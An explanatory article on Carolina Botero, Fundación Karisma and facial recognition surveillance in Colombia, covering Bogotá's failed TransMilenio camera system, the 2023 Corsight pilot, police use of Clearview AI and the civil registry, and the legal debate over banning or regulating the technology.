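# Carolina Botero on facial recognition and state surveillance in Colombia

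## Carolina Botero, Fundación Karisma and their test for state surveillance

Carolina Botero Cabrera is a Colombian lawyer and newspaper columnist who writes about technology and human rights. For more than a decade she directed Fundación Karisma, a digital rights organisation in Bogotá. Karisma studies, among other things, how the Colombian state watches people through facial recognition cameras in public places and through profiling (*perfilamiento*), in which the police, the military or civilian intelligence compile files on a person's contacts, opinions and movements.

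### Botero and Karisma

Fundación Karisma was founded in 2003. In a paper on human rights in Colombia's national development plan, it described its purpose as protecting and promoting human rights and social justice in the design and use of digital technologies (Fundación Karisma, 2022).

Botero holds a master's degree in international law and cooperation from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and another in commercial and contracting law from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. She was Karisma's executive director until 2024. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, gave her one of its annual awards that September, and EFF (2024) said in the announcement that she had left the post earlier that year. Creative Commons' biography *Carolina Botero* still lists her as Karisma's chief executive. In 2026 EFF listed her as a member of the advisory board of CELE,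 a centre for the study of freedom of expression.

EFF's accounts of Botero's career focus more on copyright and access to knowledge than on cameras. Karisma and EFF worked together to help Diego Gómez, a graduate student who faced criminal charges for sharing another student's master's thesis online and eventually won his case. Botero also helped defeat a copyright law that would have brought a notice-and-takedown regime to Colombia. According to EFF's report of the award ceremony, her opposition to the law made her a target of government surveillance.

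Her columns appear in El Espectador, a national daily, and La Silla Vacía, a news site. El Espectador ran Botero Cabrera's *El gran hermano* (2015) ("Big Brother") in February 2015, and she was still writing for the paper in December 2026. In *Cuando la publicidad abre la puerta del espionaje* (2026) she warned that companies behind digital advertising spy on people and make cyberattacks easier. Two weeks later, in *¿Y si la tecnología deja de funcionar?* (2026), she wrote about how daily life depends on computer systems. Her column of 5 December, *Cuando alguien pide un crédito a tu nombre* (2026), is about the theft of her identity, which put her in a credit bureau's files, and how she got the bank to answer.

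### How a camera finds a face

*Tecnologías de reconocimiento facial en Colombia* (Flórez Rojas and Camelo Pimienta, 2023) divides facial recognition into three stages. The software first detects a face in an image and crops away the background. It then measures the face (for example, the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin) and stores the result as a series of numbers called a template. Finally, it compares that template with one or more templates stored earlier.

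The comparison produces a similarity score, and the system raises an alert when that score is above a threshold set by its operator. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people on the watch list, the set of faces the system searches for, but also produces more false matches, alerts in which the system mistakes one person for another. Raising it reduces false matches but misses more people on the list. Light, pose and age all affect the score, so no threshold eliminates both errors.

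The number of false alerts depends on how many innocent people are scanned as well as on the error rate. A hypothetical network might scan two million faces a day, 200 of them belonging to people on the watch list. If it catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, the police receive 180 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is correct.

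Facial recognition can be used for verification or identification. In verification, the system compares a face with one stored image to check that a person is who they say they are, as at an airport passport gate. The person normally knows about the check and has supplied the image for it. In identification, the system compares a face with every image in a database to find out who the person is, as when the police look for a wanted person in a crowd.

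Karisma objects mainly to identifying people in public. To find one fugitive, a facial recognition system has to measure every passing face and compare it with a watch list, whether or not the person has done anything to attract attention. *Análisis del fallido sistema de videovigilancia inteligente para Transmilenio* (Sáenz and Spanger, 2018), Karisma's report on a failed camera project in Bogotá's bus system, concludes that all passers-by become suspects. It adds that cameras, unlike fingerprint readers, work at a distance, so people may not notice the check and have no chance to refuse it.

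Facial recognition differs from a police officer who has memorised a wanted poster, although both look at everybody. The officer is visible, takes no biometric measurements and cannot compare thousands of faces an hour with a long list. Deleting non-matching templates at once may leave innocent people much as they were, but passers-by cannot check that the deletion takes place. Sáenz and Spanger argued in 2018 that bad light, awkward angles and crowds made facial recognition unreliable in open spaces. That part of their case is weaker now that accuracy has improved a good deal, but the objection to scanning everyone remains, because even a camera that never made a mistake would have to check every face.

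### The four-part test

Pilar Sáenz and Ann Spanger wrote the 2018 report for Karisma, with funding from the campaign group Privacy International. Botero was one of its four reviewers but did not write it, so the report's test and wording are Karisma's rather than her own.

Sáenz and Spanger accept that the state may use surveillance to protect life and property, which are constitutionally valid aims. Because of what surveillance does to other rights, though, they would allow it only in exceptional cases and only if it meets four requirements:

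1. legality;
2. an imperative aim;
3. necessity, suitability and proportionality;
4. judicial control and due process.

Legality means that a law has to provide for the measure, so the authorities cannot simply buy it. An imperative aim is one pressing enough to justify interfering with rights at all. The third requirement combines three questions: whether the measure works for its purpose (suitability), whether there is a less harmful way to get the same result (necessity), and whether the benefit justifies the remaining harm to rights (proportionality). The fourth requires judges to supervise the measure and gives the people it affects a way to contest it.

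Unusually, the authorities must run the test twice, first on the camera and then on the biometric matching. A camera at a station with many robberies might well pass, since investigators can use the footage after a crime. Using the same camera to measure faces changes its purpose from recording crimes to finding fugitives, so the authorities would also have to show whom they are looking for, why ordinary police work cannot find them, and why the gain justifies checking everyone else. Sáenz and Spanger consider the choice of whom to search for central, because without it nobody can judge whether it makes sense to check millions of people a day to find hundreds. They also want the authorities to publish the assessment in the documents that justify putting cameras in a particular place. They found no such analysis in the bus project.

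The second run of the test is easy to skip. Caeiro (2022), in *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, observes that in cities with video monitoring, adding facial recognition often takes only a software update. If the authorities assess a system only when they install equipment, a camera approved for recording can start matching faces years later without new equipment or another review.

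The requirements have two sources. Sáenz and Spanger cite the 2013 International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance, better known as Necessary and Proportionate, which civil society groups drew up. The first seven of the thirteen principles (legality, legitimate aim, necessity, adequacy, proportionality, competent judicial authority and due process) correspond closely to Karisma's four requirements. The principles are not a treaty and do not bind governments. The second source is Colombian law, which carries more legal weight. In judgment T-407 of 2012, Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised that cameras in public space can affect freedom of expression, assembly and privacy, as well as a person's ability to decide "how to present oneself to the world". Sáenz and Spanger infer that any installation must pass the Court's proportionality test, which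 largely overlaps with their second and third requirements.

Judicial control is the hardest of the four to apply to cameras. The 2013 principles cover communications surveillance, where an investigator can name a person or a telephone line and a judge can approve or refuse the request. A camera that scans a crowd has no single target. A judge could approve each name on the watch list, the place and period of the search, or the whole system, which would be very different safeguards. Sáenz and Spanger do not choose among them.

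### Biometric data under Law 1581 of 2012

Article 15 of Colombia's 1991 constitution includes habeas data, the right to know, update and correct the information held about oneself. Flórez Rojas and Camelo Pimienta explain that the Constitutional Court treats it as a fundamental right, separate from privacy and the right to a good name. The right is of little use to people who never learn that a camera has collected their facial data.

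Article 5 of Law 1581 of 2012, Colombia's general data protection statute, classifies biometric data as sensitive, along with data on health, ethnic origin and political views, because misuse can expose a person to discrimination. Article 6 prohibits the processing of sensitive data except in listed cases, the first of which is the person's explicit authorisation. Sáenz and Spanger base their legal argument on this rule. They doubt that a mass transport system may lawfully collect its passengers' biometric data at all, and they argue that creating a database of faces for the cameras to search requires a law, because it affects fundamental rights.

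The argument from consent is incomplete, because article 6 waives explicit authorisation where the law does not require it, and article 10 lists such cases. These are information that a public body requires in the exercise of its legal functions or that a court orders, public data, medical emergencies, civil registry data, and historical, statistical or scientific work that the law authorises. The police could say that finding people with arrest warrants is one of their legal functions. Karisma has a better answer in the first part of its own test, because a general duty to catch fugitives is not a law that permits measuring everyone else's face. When they wrote, Sáenz and Spanger found no Colombian statute on biometrics in video surveillance. They did find article 237 of the police code, which gives the police access to the information in public-space surveillance systems but does not mention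 matching.

A 2025 Constitutional Court ruling, published by Rama Judicial, Colombia's judicial branch, gives that answer some support. The Court held that a bill with significant exceptions and limits to children's habeas data protection had to go through Congress as a statutory law. Such laws need an absolute majority, and the Court reviews them before they take effect. The case concerned children under twelve, so it applies to facial recognition only by analogy.

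Article 2 of the statute exempts databases kept for national security and defence, and those containing intelligence and counterintelligence information, from most of its rules. The law's general principles, such as a defined purpose and restricted access, still apply to these databases within the limits of the law and of official secrecy. The national security exemption depends on a database's purpose, so it is debatable whether a watch list of people wanted for ordinary robbery qualifies just because the police keep it.

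### Ban or regulation

Sáenz and Spanger write that cameras do help to solve crimes, but they ask for evidence and safeguards before the state spends money on them. Karisma later signed a much stronger joint call, published on its site as *Biometric tech in public spaces enable discriminatory surveillance*. It demands "an outright ban" on uses of facial recognition and remote biometric recognition that enable mass surveillance or discriminatory targeted surveillance. Access Now, Amnesty Tech, Human Rights Watch and more than 170 other advocates also signed it. Karisma's page does not name Botero.

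The 2018 test and the call for a ban are compatible on cameras, because the ban would cover facial recognition but not ordinary recording. They conflict on matching. A matching system could in principle pass the 2018 test if it were backed by a proper law and good evidence and used a narrow watch list, whereas a ban would rule it out whatever the evidence. The ban can be read as the result of applying the test to mass scanning and finding that such scanning always fails on proportionality, but the 2018 report does not make that claim.

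No known column by Botero endorses or rejects a ban on biometric matching. The closest piece is a March 2016 article on Bogotá's cameras, which she wrote with Juan Diego Castañeda and Amalia Toledo. Sáenz and Spanger cite it when they discuss a European charter for the democratic use of video surveillance, which sets conditions for cameras, including necessity, independent supervision and citizen participation. Botero's view of a ban can't be inferred from that citation.

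Caeiro makes the best case for regulating facial recognition instead of banning it. She calls the arguments for a ban compelling, especially the danger that the technology will deepen Latin America's inequalities and discrimination, but she prefers regulation for political reasons. City governments adopt facial recognition because it signals to voters that they are doing something about crime. In 2022 she counted Colombia among eight countries in the region that were using it or had run trials, mostly without robust rules, and bans did not appear to be open for debate. Campaigners who hold out for a ban may therefore end up with the worst outcome, continued use with inadequate safeguards. She recommends stronger safeguards where systems already exist, public debate before new ones, and "no-go" zones that rule out certain uses. She also considers a moratorium until safeguards are in place.

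This argument is about what governments will accept. It shows that regulation is better than unregulated use, which few of the signatories would dispute, but leaves open whether regulation is better than a ban that a legislature was willing to pass. It also assumes that authorities that bought the systems through opaque procurement, on weak legal grounds, would obey stricter rules. They might also ignore a ban, though a breach of it would be easier to spot than a badly kept watch list.

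The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Caeiro's first example of a no-go zone is the indiscriminate use of live facial recognition, which is also the main use the signatories want to ban. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 combines both approaches. It prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, and a judge or an independent authority must generally approve each use beforehand. Supporters of regulation can accept such exceptions, but supporters of an outright ban object that even a search for one missing child requires measuring the face of everyone who passes the camera.

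## Facial recognition in Bogotá's TransMilenio bus system

Bogotá has twice tried to use facial recognition to find wanted people in TransMilenio, the express bus network that carries millions of passengers a day. The city bought its own system in 2015 but never put it into regular use. In 2023 the police tested a vendor's software in TransMilenio for 30 days and announced a few arrests.

### The 2015 system

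The city called its first system SIVIT, the Spanish initials of "integrated intelligent video surveillance system for TransMilenio". The city's security fund, the Fondo de Vigilancia y Seguridad, hired EMTEL, a telecommunications company from Popayán, to install it with face-matching software from FaceFirst. *Rostros en la mira* (Prieto Otálora, 2025) is a journalism thesis that draws on formal information requests to city agencies. It reports that the contract started at 7,754 million pesos and reached 11,758 million by September 2015, an increase of about half. Biometric Update's *Bogotá mass transit system to test biometric security solution*, a trade report on the launch, put the cost at 12,000 million pesos, then about 4.6 million dollars. The fund's manager, Máximo Noriega, said that covering every station and bus would cost another 200,000 million pesos.

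SIVIT had 24 facial recognition cameras and 140 ordinary ones. Sáenz and Spanger reproduce the fund's list, which puts the 24 in five stations: Portal Américas, Portal 80, Avenida Jiménez, Ricaurte and Héroes. Prieto Otálora says ten stations in one passage and eight in another, but the fund's list has only seven, even counting those with ordinary cameras. Sáenz and Spanger found it odd that Portal Norte, the busiest station and one of those with the most robberies, got none. They link this to research suggesting that surveillance tends to focus on marginalised areas, though the omission of one station is weak evidence of that.

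According to the contract papers, a computer in each station was meant to measure the faces from the station's cameras and compare them with a local copy of the watch list, which a control centre would keep up to date. A strong match would send an alert to the phones of security staff at the station. After a doubtful match, the system would follow the person so that someone could compare the images by eye. One operator would handle the alerts for the whole system and steer the ordinary cameras to keep the suspect in view. The designers wanted the system to search more than a million records within seconds.

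In March 2015, officials described the system as if all this were already in place. Jaramillo reports in *TransMilenio cameras would allow capture in 15 seconds* that Noriega said the police were running SIVIT with a database of "thousands of faces" and made arrests less than 15 seconds after identification. At a demonstration, the cameras recognised a journalist wearing a hat and dark glasses. The only database that Sáenz and Spanger could trace held 96 test records. At the launch, a security expert at the Universidad Externado told reporters that the authorities would first have to register offenders biometrically, because ordinary photographs on file would not be enough.

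### A system without a watch list

SIVIT was due to start on 20 March 2015. That September the fund's administrative manager, Jairo Osorio, said in a radio interview that the cameras showed live pictures but recorded nothing and had no connection to the police. In 2016 the city government admitted that nobody had consulted the metropolitan police before the purchase, and that the police had no database for the cameras to search. The fund, by then under new management, promised to have one within six months. It was negotiating with the police, the prosecutors and the Registraduría, the national civil registry, which holds the facial images of adult citizens. Sáenz and Spanger found no sign that anyone ever built the database.

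The fund now said that the list would contain "convicted persons", a phrase that Sáenz and Spanger did not find in any earlier account of the project. They call it ambiguous. Some convicted people are already in prison or have served their sentences, while a person wanted on an arrest warrant may never have stood trial. The definition would also have greatly affected the size of the list. Colombian courts handed down about 51,000 convictions in 2015, and the authorities made about 260,000 arrests, 50,000 of them in Bogotá.

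Sáenz and Spanger argue that a database of this kind needs a law, so agreement among the agencies would not have been enough. Neither the fund nor TransMilenio had the power to create the database. The project's requirements covered camera types, processing speed and connections, and were written on the assumption that a database existed. Sáenz and Spanger found no study of the system's necessity, proportionality or effect on rights, and no decision about who would be responsible for the data.

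They used only material published by public bodies, the contractor and the press, arguing that anyone should be able to judge such a project from public documents. This method can show that the city published no assessment, but it cannot rule out an unpublished one. Still, a city that had carefully assessed the system would presumably have known whom it was looking for and who would supply images of their faces.

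In 2017, city councillor Julio César Acosta called SIVIT "a monument to waste". Sáenz and Spanger agreed that it wasted money but thought he had missed the larger problem, which was that it treated every passenger as a suspect. At the end of 2017, they still could not tell whether the equipment was in use.

TransMilenio S.A., the company that runs the network, later replied to Prieto Otálora that FaceFirst had never been activated because the police had not supplied the "black list". It added that the city's Security Secretariat had put the cameras back into use in 2018 as ordinary surveillance cameras. This supports Karisma's conclusion that SIVIT never went into operation, although the software must have run at least during the tests. The project stalled for administrative reasons, so its failure does not show whether a court would have found the scanning proportionate.

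### Botero's own writing

Botero Cabrera's column *El gran hermano* appeared in February 2015, a month before SIVIT's launch, but its title and date are not enough to establish whether it was about TransMilenio or what it argued. No later column by her on SIVIT or the 2023 pilot is known. Her 2016 article with Castañeda and Toledo is about surveillance cameras and the idea of the smart city, according to its subtitle. Her only documented role in the TransMilenio case is as a reviewer of Karisma's 2018 report.

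### The report of use against protesters in 2019

Prieto Otálora also writes that the metropolitan police admitted using facial recognition to identify protesters involved in disturbances during the 2019 national strike. She presents this as part of the history of the TransMilenio cameras but gives no source, and no other account of the admission is known. The claim is also hard to reconcile with TransMilenio's statement to her that the cameras had worked without facial recognition since 2018. The police may have used other software on footage from the city's wider network, which had 4,927 cameras by the end of 2019, but this is a guess.

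The worry that facial recognition could be used against protesters predates the strike. In 2018 Sáenz and Spanger cited press reports that the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, had monitored protesters and that an anonymous website in Russia had identified people who attended an anti-corruption march. A system built to find fugitives can be used to look for protesters, without any new cameras, if someone adds their faces to the watch list. A law authorising such a system would therefore have to specify who may go on the list and who checks it.

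### The 2023 pilot

In October 2023 the police tried again, this time with software from the Israeli company Corsight AI. The company announced that its 30-day trial had used 20 cameras and a watch list of more than 5,000 people with active court orders in Bogotá. According to Prieto Otálora, Lieutenant Colonel Jader Llerena, who commanded the police in TransMilenio, expected the Registraduría to supply the database. SIVIT had failed because the police had not settled whom to look for, and the watch list solved that problem. Judges had issued the orders, but an order to arrest one person does not authorise the police to measure the faces of everyone else in the station.

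Corsight's announcement says that the system led to the "apprehension" of six people in the first two weeks, one for homicide and five for theft, but that one of the six escaped, which leaves five arrests. Later accounts omit the escape. Biometric Update's *Corsight’s real-time biometric surveillance in Bogotá public transit results in six arrests* gives the figure as six in its headline, and AI Justice Atlas' *Colombia*, a University of Oxford guide, also counts six people apprehended.

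The number of alerts is less clear. Prieto Otálora, relying on press reports, says the cameras alerted the police to ten suspects, of whom they caught six. According to IFSEC Insider's *Bogotá Police using facial recognition to enable arrest of murder and theft*, the software recognised "a further 10" people, which would make 16. If ten is the total, four alerts led to no capture, and none of these accounts explains whether the software was wrong or the suspects got away.

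The camera figures vary even more, mostly because the sources count different things. Prieto Otálora writes that Corsight's software ran on 783 cameras, and elsewhere gives 788, but Biometric Update explains that the whole network had almost 800 cameras and only 20 took part. Prieto Otálora also writes that the 2023 operation installed 24 facial recognition cameras. She names the same five stations where SIVIT's 24 cameras had stood since 2015, so these are probably the same cameras. In *TransMilenio will install 168 HD video surveillance cameras*, Jaramillo quotes an official as saying that all 168 would allow facial identification.

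| Cameras | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Cameras in the 2023 pilot | Corsight AI |
| 24 | SIVIT's facial recognition cameras | Sáenz and Spanger |
| 164 | All SIVIT cameras, including ordinary ones | Sáenz and Spanger |
| 168 | High-definition cameras announced for TransMilenio | Jaramillo |
| Almost 800 | Cameras across the network at the time of the pilot | Biometric Update |

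Even the 20 cameras may not all have scanned faces at the same time. Corsight says the trial ran on four "rotating" licences (IFSEC Insider says two), which suggests the police moved the software from camera to camera. Nobody has published how many faces the software checked.

### TransMilenio's denial

TransMilenio told Prieto Otálora that it had no facial recognition system operating in its video surveillance "to date". It added that only the competent authorities could use such technology for judicial purposes. In Corsight's announcement, Llerena said the police had "linked this software to the Mass Transportation System".

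The thesis gives inconsistent evidence about when Prieto Otálora sent her request. She dates it to 9 June 2023, four months before the pilot, and if that is right, the pilot does not contradict the denial. But she also says she wrote after reviewing press coverage from 2023 and 2024, and she dates one of the later replies to July 2024. She therefore more likely sent the request in 2024, after the pilot had ended.

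If that dating is right, both statements can be true, because the police ran the trial, a vendor owned the software, and the 30 days were long over when TransMilenio answered. The right of habeas data entitles a passenger to ask whether a camera measured her face. TransMilenio's answer did not help her find out, because she would have had to know already to ask the police.

The Security Secretariat also denied having acquired facial recognition, but it gave Prieto Otálora the details of the EMTEL contract, which called for a system with facial recognition, identification of individuals and automatic alerts. The Secretariat may have meant that it had not bought such a system itself, since the security fund had made that contract. It confirmed buying software in 2023 that analyses stored video for investigations. Prieto Otálora distinguishes this software from facial recognition, but she describes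 it as comparing the recordings with other images to find similarities. If those images are of faces, the software differs from live facial recognition mainly in that the search happens later.

### What the arrests can show

Llerena said that arresting people on the list would make the public feel safer. Corsight's regional sales manager, Karla López, said that the pilot showed the technology's potential to deter crime. Both statements have reasonable support. In a Chamber of Commerce survey reported when SIVIT was launched, 89% of users considered the stations unsafe. No officer can memorise 5,000 faces, and in two weeks the police arrested five people wanted by the courts. Llerena also presented the trial as a way to find the system's faults before deciding on wider use, which is the right order.

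The pilot's results do not show how many of the five people the police would have caught anyway. Semana's *Más de 2.800 cámaras vigilan TransMilenio* (2026) reports that the network's control centre had helped in 959 arrests by mid-June of that year, or about 40 a week. That figure is not a suitable baseline for the pilot because it comes from a different year and a much larger set of cameras, and it may cover different offences. El Espectador's *¿Qué pasa con las cámaras de Transmilenio?* (2026) reports a complaint about 617 of the network's cameras, which TransMilenio disputes with its own figures.

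A fair test would have compared similar stations over the same weeks, some with face matching and some without it but with the same number of officers. Testing López's claim about deterrence would also require crime figures, which Corsight's announcement doesn't include. Andrés Macías, a security specialist at the Universidad Externado, told Prieto Otálora that the authorities should have followed up the pilot to see whether it worked. He also suspected that they might never have set a concrete goal for it, without which nobody can judge whether five arrests were a success.

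The missing error rates matter just as much. In a hypothetical scan of 100,000 faces, including those of five wanted people, software that detects 90% of wanted people would give four or five correct alerts. If it also made one false match per 1,000 faces, it would give about 100 false alerts, so only about one alert in 23 would be correct.

The pilot's six captures from ten alerts look far better than that. The cameras may have scanned few people, the police may have set a strict threshold, or operators may have thrown out weak matches before anyone counted them. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 faces a day for two weeks, four false alerts would mean one error per 350,000 faces. A strict threshold might achieve that, but the system would then miss more wanted people. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart only if the police published the number of faces scanned, the alerts that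 operators discarded and an estimate of how many wanted people the system missed.

The number of false matches also depends on the length of the watch list, because the software compares each passing face with every entry. In the illustration, one false match per 1,000 faces on a list of 5,000 works out at one error per five million comparisons. At that rate, SIVIT's 96 test records would produce about two false alerts per 100,000 faces. The million records that SIVIT's designers had in mind would produce about 18,000, unless the operators raised the threshold. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which is a simplification. A successful demonstration with 96 faces was therefore very weak evidence of how SIVIT would have performed with a real list.

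Even with a low false-match rate, mistakes in the list could lead police to detain the wrong passenger. Prieto Otálora recounts the case of Guillermo Ibarrola, whom police in Buenos Aires arrested at a railway station in 2019 after a facial recognition alert. The software had recognised his face correctly, but a badly drafted arrest order had led it to search for him instead of a man with the same name who was wanted for a violent robbery. Ibarrola spent about a week in custody.

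## Face searches by the police and by other cities

The Colombian police can also look for someone without installing software on any camera. They compare a photograph they already have, perhaps from a security video or a phone, with a large collection of faces. The American company Clearview AI has gathered one such collection from the internet. The Registraduría holds another because it issues the country's identity cards.

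### Clearview AI and the police

On 3 December 2026 El Espectador published an investigation of police contracts for Clearview's software. Herrera Durán (2026) reported in *La Policía usa Clearview AI, herramienta multada por violar normas* that the police use a tool whose maker has been fined in several countries for breaking data protection rules. According to Pulzo's version of the story, *Policía colombiana adopta Clearview AI* (2026), several directorates of the National Police obtained contracts worth millions in 2023. The Corsight pilot in TransMilenio took place the same year. Corsight publicised the pilot's arrests within weeks, but El Espectador reported on the Clearview contracts three years after the police obtained them.

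The US State Department's bureau for narcotics and law enforcement, which equips foreign police forces, planned to buy two one-year Clearview AI licences, one for five users and one for ten, and donate them to the Colombian police. The embassy in Bogotá considered Clearview the only brand that met its requirements, according to Biometric Update's *State Department moves to buy Clearview AI licenses for Colombia police*. The procurement papers list the recipient as DIPRO, the police directorate for protection and special services, but omit the price and the kinds of case in which officers would use the software. They require at least eight hours of training and a confidentiality agreement between the supplier and the police. These details come from a notice of intent, which does not show whether the licences were delivered.

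DIPRO protects children, tourists, heritage sites, threatened people and diplomats. Poulson's *Narcotics arm of U.S. State Department is buying Clearview AI licenses* reports that its organisation chart also includes counter-intelligence. An officer trying to identify a child in an abuse video has a strong reason to search the internet, since the child will not be on any watch list. A counter-intelligence officer could use the same licence to identify people in a photograph of a political meeting. Law 1581 exempts counter-intelligence databases from most of its rules. Without a stated purpose, nobody outside the police can tell which of these uses the Americans meant to pay for.

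Poulson cites a leaked sales presentation from December 2021, first reported by The Washington Post, that documents Clearview's early launch in Colombia and other Latin American countries. Clearview's main sales partner in the region was Securiport, which makes biometric systems for airports. In 2024, TIME described a trial in which Clearview gave its tool to a group of Latin American police officers, investigators and prosecutors.

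Karisma is not known to have responded to El Espectador's investigation. Botero's column in the same newspaper two days later was about her stolen identity.

### Searching the internet for a face

Clearview's software copies photographs from websites and social networks and turns each face into a template. A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software finds the stored faces most like it. The Dutch data protection authority called the collection illegal and fined Clearview 30.5 million euros in 2024, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Prieto Otálora cites the company's own figures of more than 40 billion images and 99.9% accuracy. Herrera Durán reported in *Clearview AI* (2026) that the collection has since grown to more than 100 billion images, all gathered without consent since 2017.

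A watch list contains people the police have decided to look for, and in the TransMilenio pilot each of them was the subject of a court order. Clearview's collection contains anybody whose photograph is online, even if only a friend or an employer posted it. The operator of a live camera may delete a passenger's template within a second of her walking past, but Clearview keeps its template of her, and any customer's search can find her.

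The internet search is more limited than live scanning in one respect. The police start with a single face that they have some reason to care about, and they could explain that reason to a judge before searching. They do not have to measure the face of everyone in a station. The problem is that the software compares that single face with the faces of people nobody suspects of anything.

The size of the collection also affects accuracy. Suppose, as in the illustration for the TransMilenio pilot, that software makes one false match in every five million comparisons. The civil registry figure below assumes 40 million adults.

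| Collection searched | Faces in it | Expected false matches for each face searched |
|---|---|---|
| Watch list in the 2023 pilot | 5,000 | 0.001 |
| Civil registry | 40 million | 8 |
| Clearview AI | 100 billion | 20,000 |

The figure of 20,000 false matches is a crude estimate, because the collection holds many pictures of the same people. No investigator would read through that many, so a system of this size has to use a much stricter threshold or show only the highest-scoring faces. But the highest-scoring face among billions is likely to look very much like the suspect even when it belongs to someone else. If the suspect has no photograph online, every result is wrong, and the officer may still see a convincing likeness at the top of the list.

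Prieto Otálora opens her thesis with an arrest in Detroit that shows the risk of treating such a likeness as an identification. Six police officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was heavily pregnant, at her home for a violent car robbery after facial recognition software had matched her to the suspect. The police held her for 11 hours, and a month later the prosecutor closed the case for lack of evidence. Her pregnancy should have made the officers doubt the match when they saw her, which suggests that requiring a human to check the result gives little protection if that person already trusts the software.

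Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, described a Clearview prototype that could go beyond naming a face and automatically research the person's online identity, background and associates. This would bring face searches close to profiling, because an officer who wanted only a name would also get some of this information.

Clearview's standard defence, that it uses public images, looks weak under Colombian law. Law 1581 waives consent for public data, but Decree 1377 of 2013, which regulates the law, excludes sensitive data from that category, and biometric data are sensitive. Posting a photograph where everyone on a social network can see it therefore does not make the template that Clearview derives from it legally public. The police would do better to argue that identifying suspects is one of their legal functions, but they would still face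 Karisma's demand for a law that specifically permits the method.

### The Registraduría's database

The police can identify most Colombians without Clearview by using ABIS, an automated biometric identification system connected to the Registraduría's database of fingerprints and faces. Fundación Karisma's *Chécheres, juguetes y armas* ("Trinkets, toys and weapons"), an inventory of police technology, explains that officers can submit a video or photograph from any source. Masks, caps and dark glasses make a match less likely and less reliable.

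Adult Colombians cannot realistically stay out of this database, since they need an identity card to vote and to deal with banks and public offices. They give the state their photographs for verification, to prove who they are, but ABIS uses the same images for identification. Karisma objects mainly to this change of purpose, which required no new photographs.

The Registraduría told Fundación Karisma that only two public bodies may search its biometric databases. The police do so under agreement 046 of 2017, and the Fiscalía, the national prosecutor's office, under agreement 021 of 2018. The national police could therefore search the faces of the whole adult population within about a year of Bogotá's failed search for a source of face images for SIVIT. The Registraduría did not say which police units have access, and Karisma could not establish whether officers need a court order. Karisma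 thinks they normally should, but says the technology is in a grey area.

An agreement between two agencies does not meet the first requirement of Karisma's 2018 test, which is a law. It is also unclear whether permission to search the database includes permission to export part of it. In its answer, the Registraduría described searches, in which the police submit a face and get back a possible identity. In 2023, however, the commander of the TransMilenio police expected a set of about 5,000 faces for a vendor's software to look for.

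Prieto Otálora quotes a police press release about new tools that can fully identify "any person" in real time and check their record by fingerprint, face or iris. This is a much broader purpose than finding people with arrest warrants. She dates the release to 2023, but she also attributes the operation it announced to President Iván Duque, who left office in 2022.

Fundación Karisma first proposes that the Registraduría hold no facial records, because their mere existence makes abuse easier. This goes further than Karisma's 2018 test, under which a narrow use might have passed. It would also weaken ordinary identity checks, because the registry could not compare faces to expose someone who applies for a card in another person's name. If the records stay, Karisma wants judicial authorisation for every identification, a ban on using the database for mass surveillance or profiling, and independent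 audits of accuracy. The police would also have to notify the people they identify and give the time, place and reason, the image used and its source, and the reliability of the result.

These fallback proposals are more practical than they may sound. A judge can approve a search for one face from one crime scene much more easily than a live camera that scans a crowd. Urgent cases would need an exception, with review afterwards. Notification would have to wait until it no longer endangered an investigation, a delay that Karisma's proposal does not mention.

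The accuracy problem is also easier to manage here than with Clearview, because the collection is smaller and each person has an official photograph. On the assumptions in the table, a search for a Colombian would return the right person and eight wrong ones, whom ordinary detective work could then eliminate. Searches for foreigners work less well. A Venezuelan migrant without Colombian citizenship has no citizen's identity card, so if she is the person in the video, every match from the citizens' register is an innocent Colombian.

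Private companies supply much of this technology. García (2026) dates the government's first facial identification contract to 2017, under President Juan Manuel Santos, in *En manos de tres multinacionales están la identificación por biometría*. NEC of Japan and Idemia of France entered the market later.

Karisma's proposals for the Registraduría leave a large gap because they do not cover Clearview. Even if Congress required a court order for every search of the state's database, an officer with a Clearview licence could still run the same photograph through the company's database. A workable law would have to regulate identifying people by their faces, whoever owns the images.

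### Karisma's inventory of police technology

*Chécheres, juguetes y armas* covers nine kinds of technology: software that extracts data from phones, devices that imitate mobile phone masts, facial recognition, body cameras, drones, tools for monitoring the internet, signals interception, jammers and crime prediction. For each, Fundación Karisma describes what it knows, its concerns and its proposals. Karisma calls the inventory partial and bases it on freedom of information requests, government policy papers, contracts, press reports and academic research. The paper credits Karisma's civic participation team and its digital security and privacy laboratory rather than individual authors, so the findings and proposals are the organisation's rather than Botero's own.

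Much of the inventory lists things Karisma did not know, though it does not say that the police refused to answer every question. For example, the police had body cameras in five departments by 2021, but Karisma did not know the models or whether they could recognise faces live. It was also unclear who kept the recordings, for how long, and who could delete them. The police bought drones in 2019, but their capabilities were also unknown. A 2021 contract worth 3,520 million pesos paid for a crime prediction model for the criminal investigation directorate.

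Listing which devices have facial recognition can understate what the police can do, as the body cameras show. Bogotá's city government has said that their footage goes to the city's video surveillance system. ABIS accepts images from any source, so an officer can save a frame and search for the face later, even if the camera has no facial recognition of its own. Karisma says the cameras exist to check on police conduct and should not become a means of watching the public.

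The inventory's chapter on facial recognition does not mention Clearview, although it cites events from 2023, the year of the contracts. Fundación Karisma has also used procurement records to find police purchases, and in a different study it traced 60 contracting processes from 2019 to 2022 in which state bodies bought technology that could monitor the internet. Procurement records are a good way to find what Colombian agencies pay for, but a licence that the American embassy buys and donates may never appear in them.

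### Medellín, the stadiums and the case for security

Facial recognition on cameras has spread beyond Bogotá's buses. In 2023, the police in Medellín chose software from Herta, a facial recognition company. Thorpe reports in *Facial recognition software utilised by police in Colombia* that the company and the police expected it to identify wanted people quickly and save officers' time. These were forecasts by the seller and its customer, made before there were any results.

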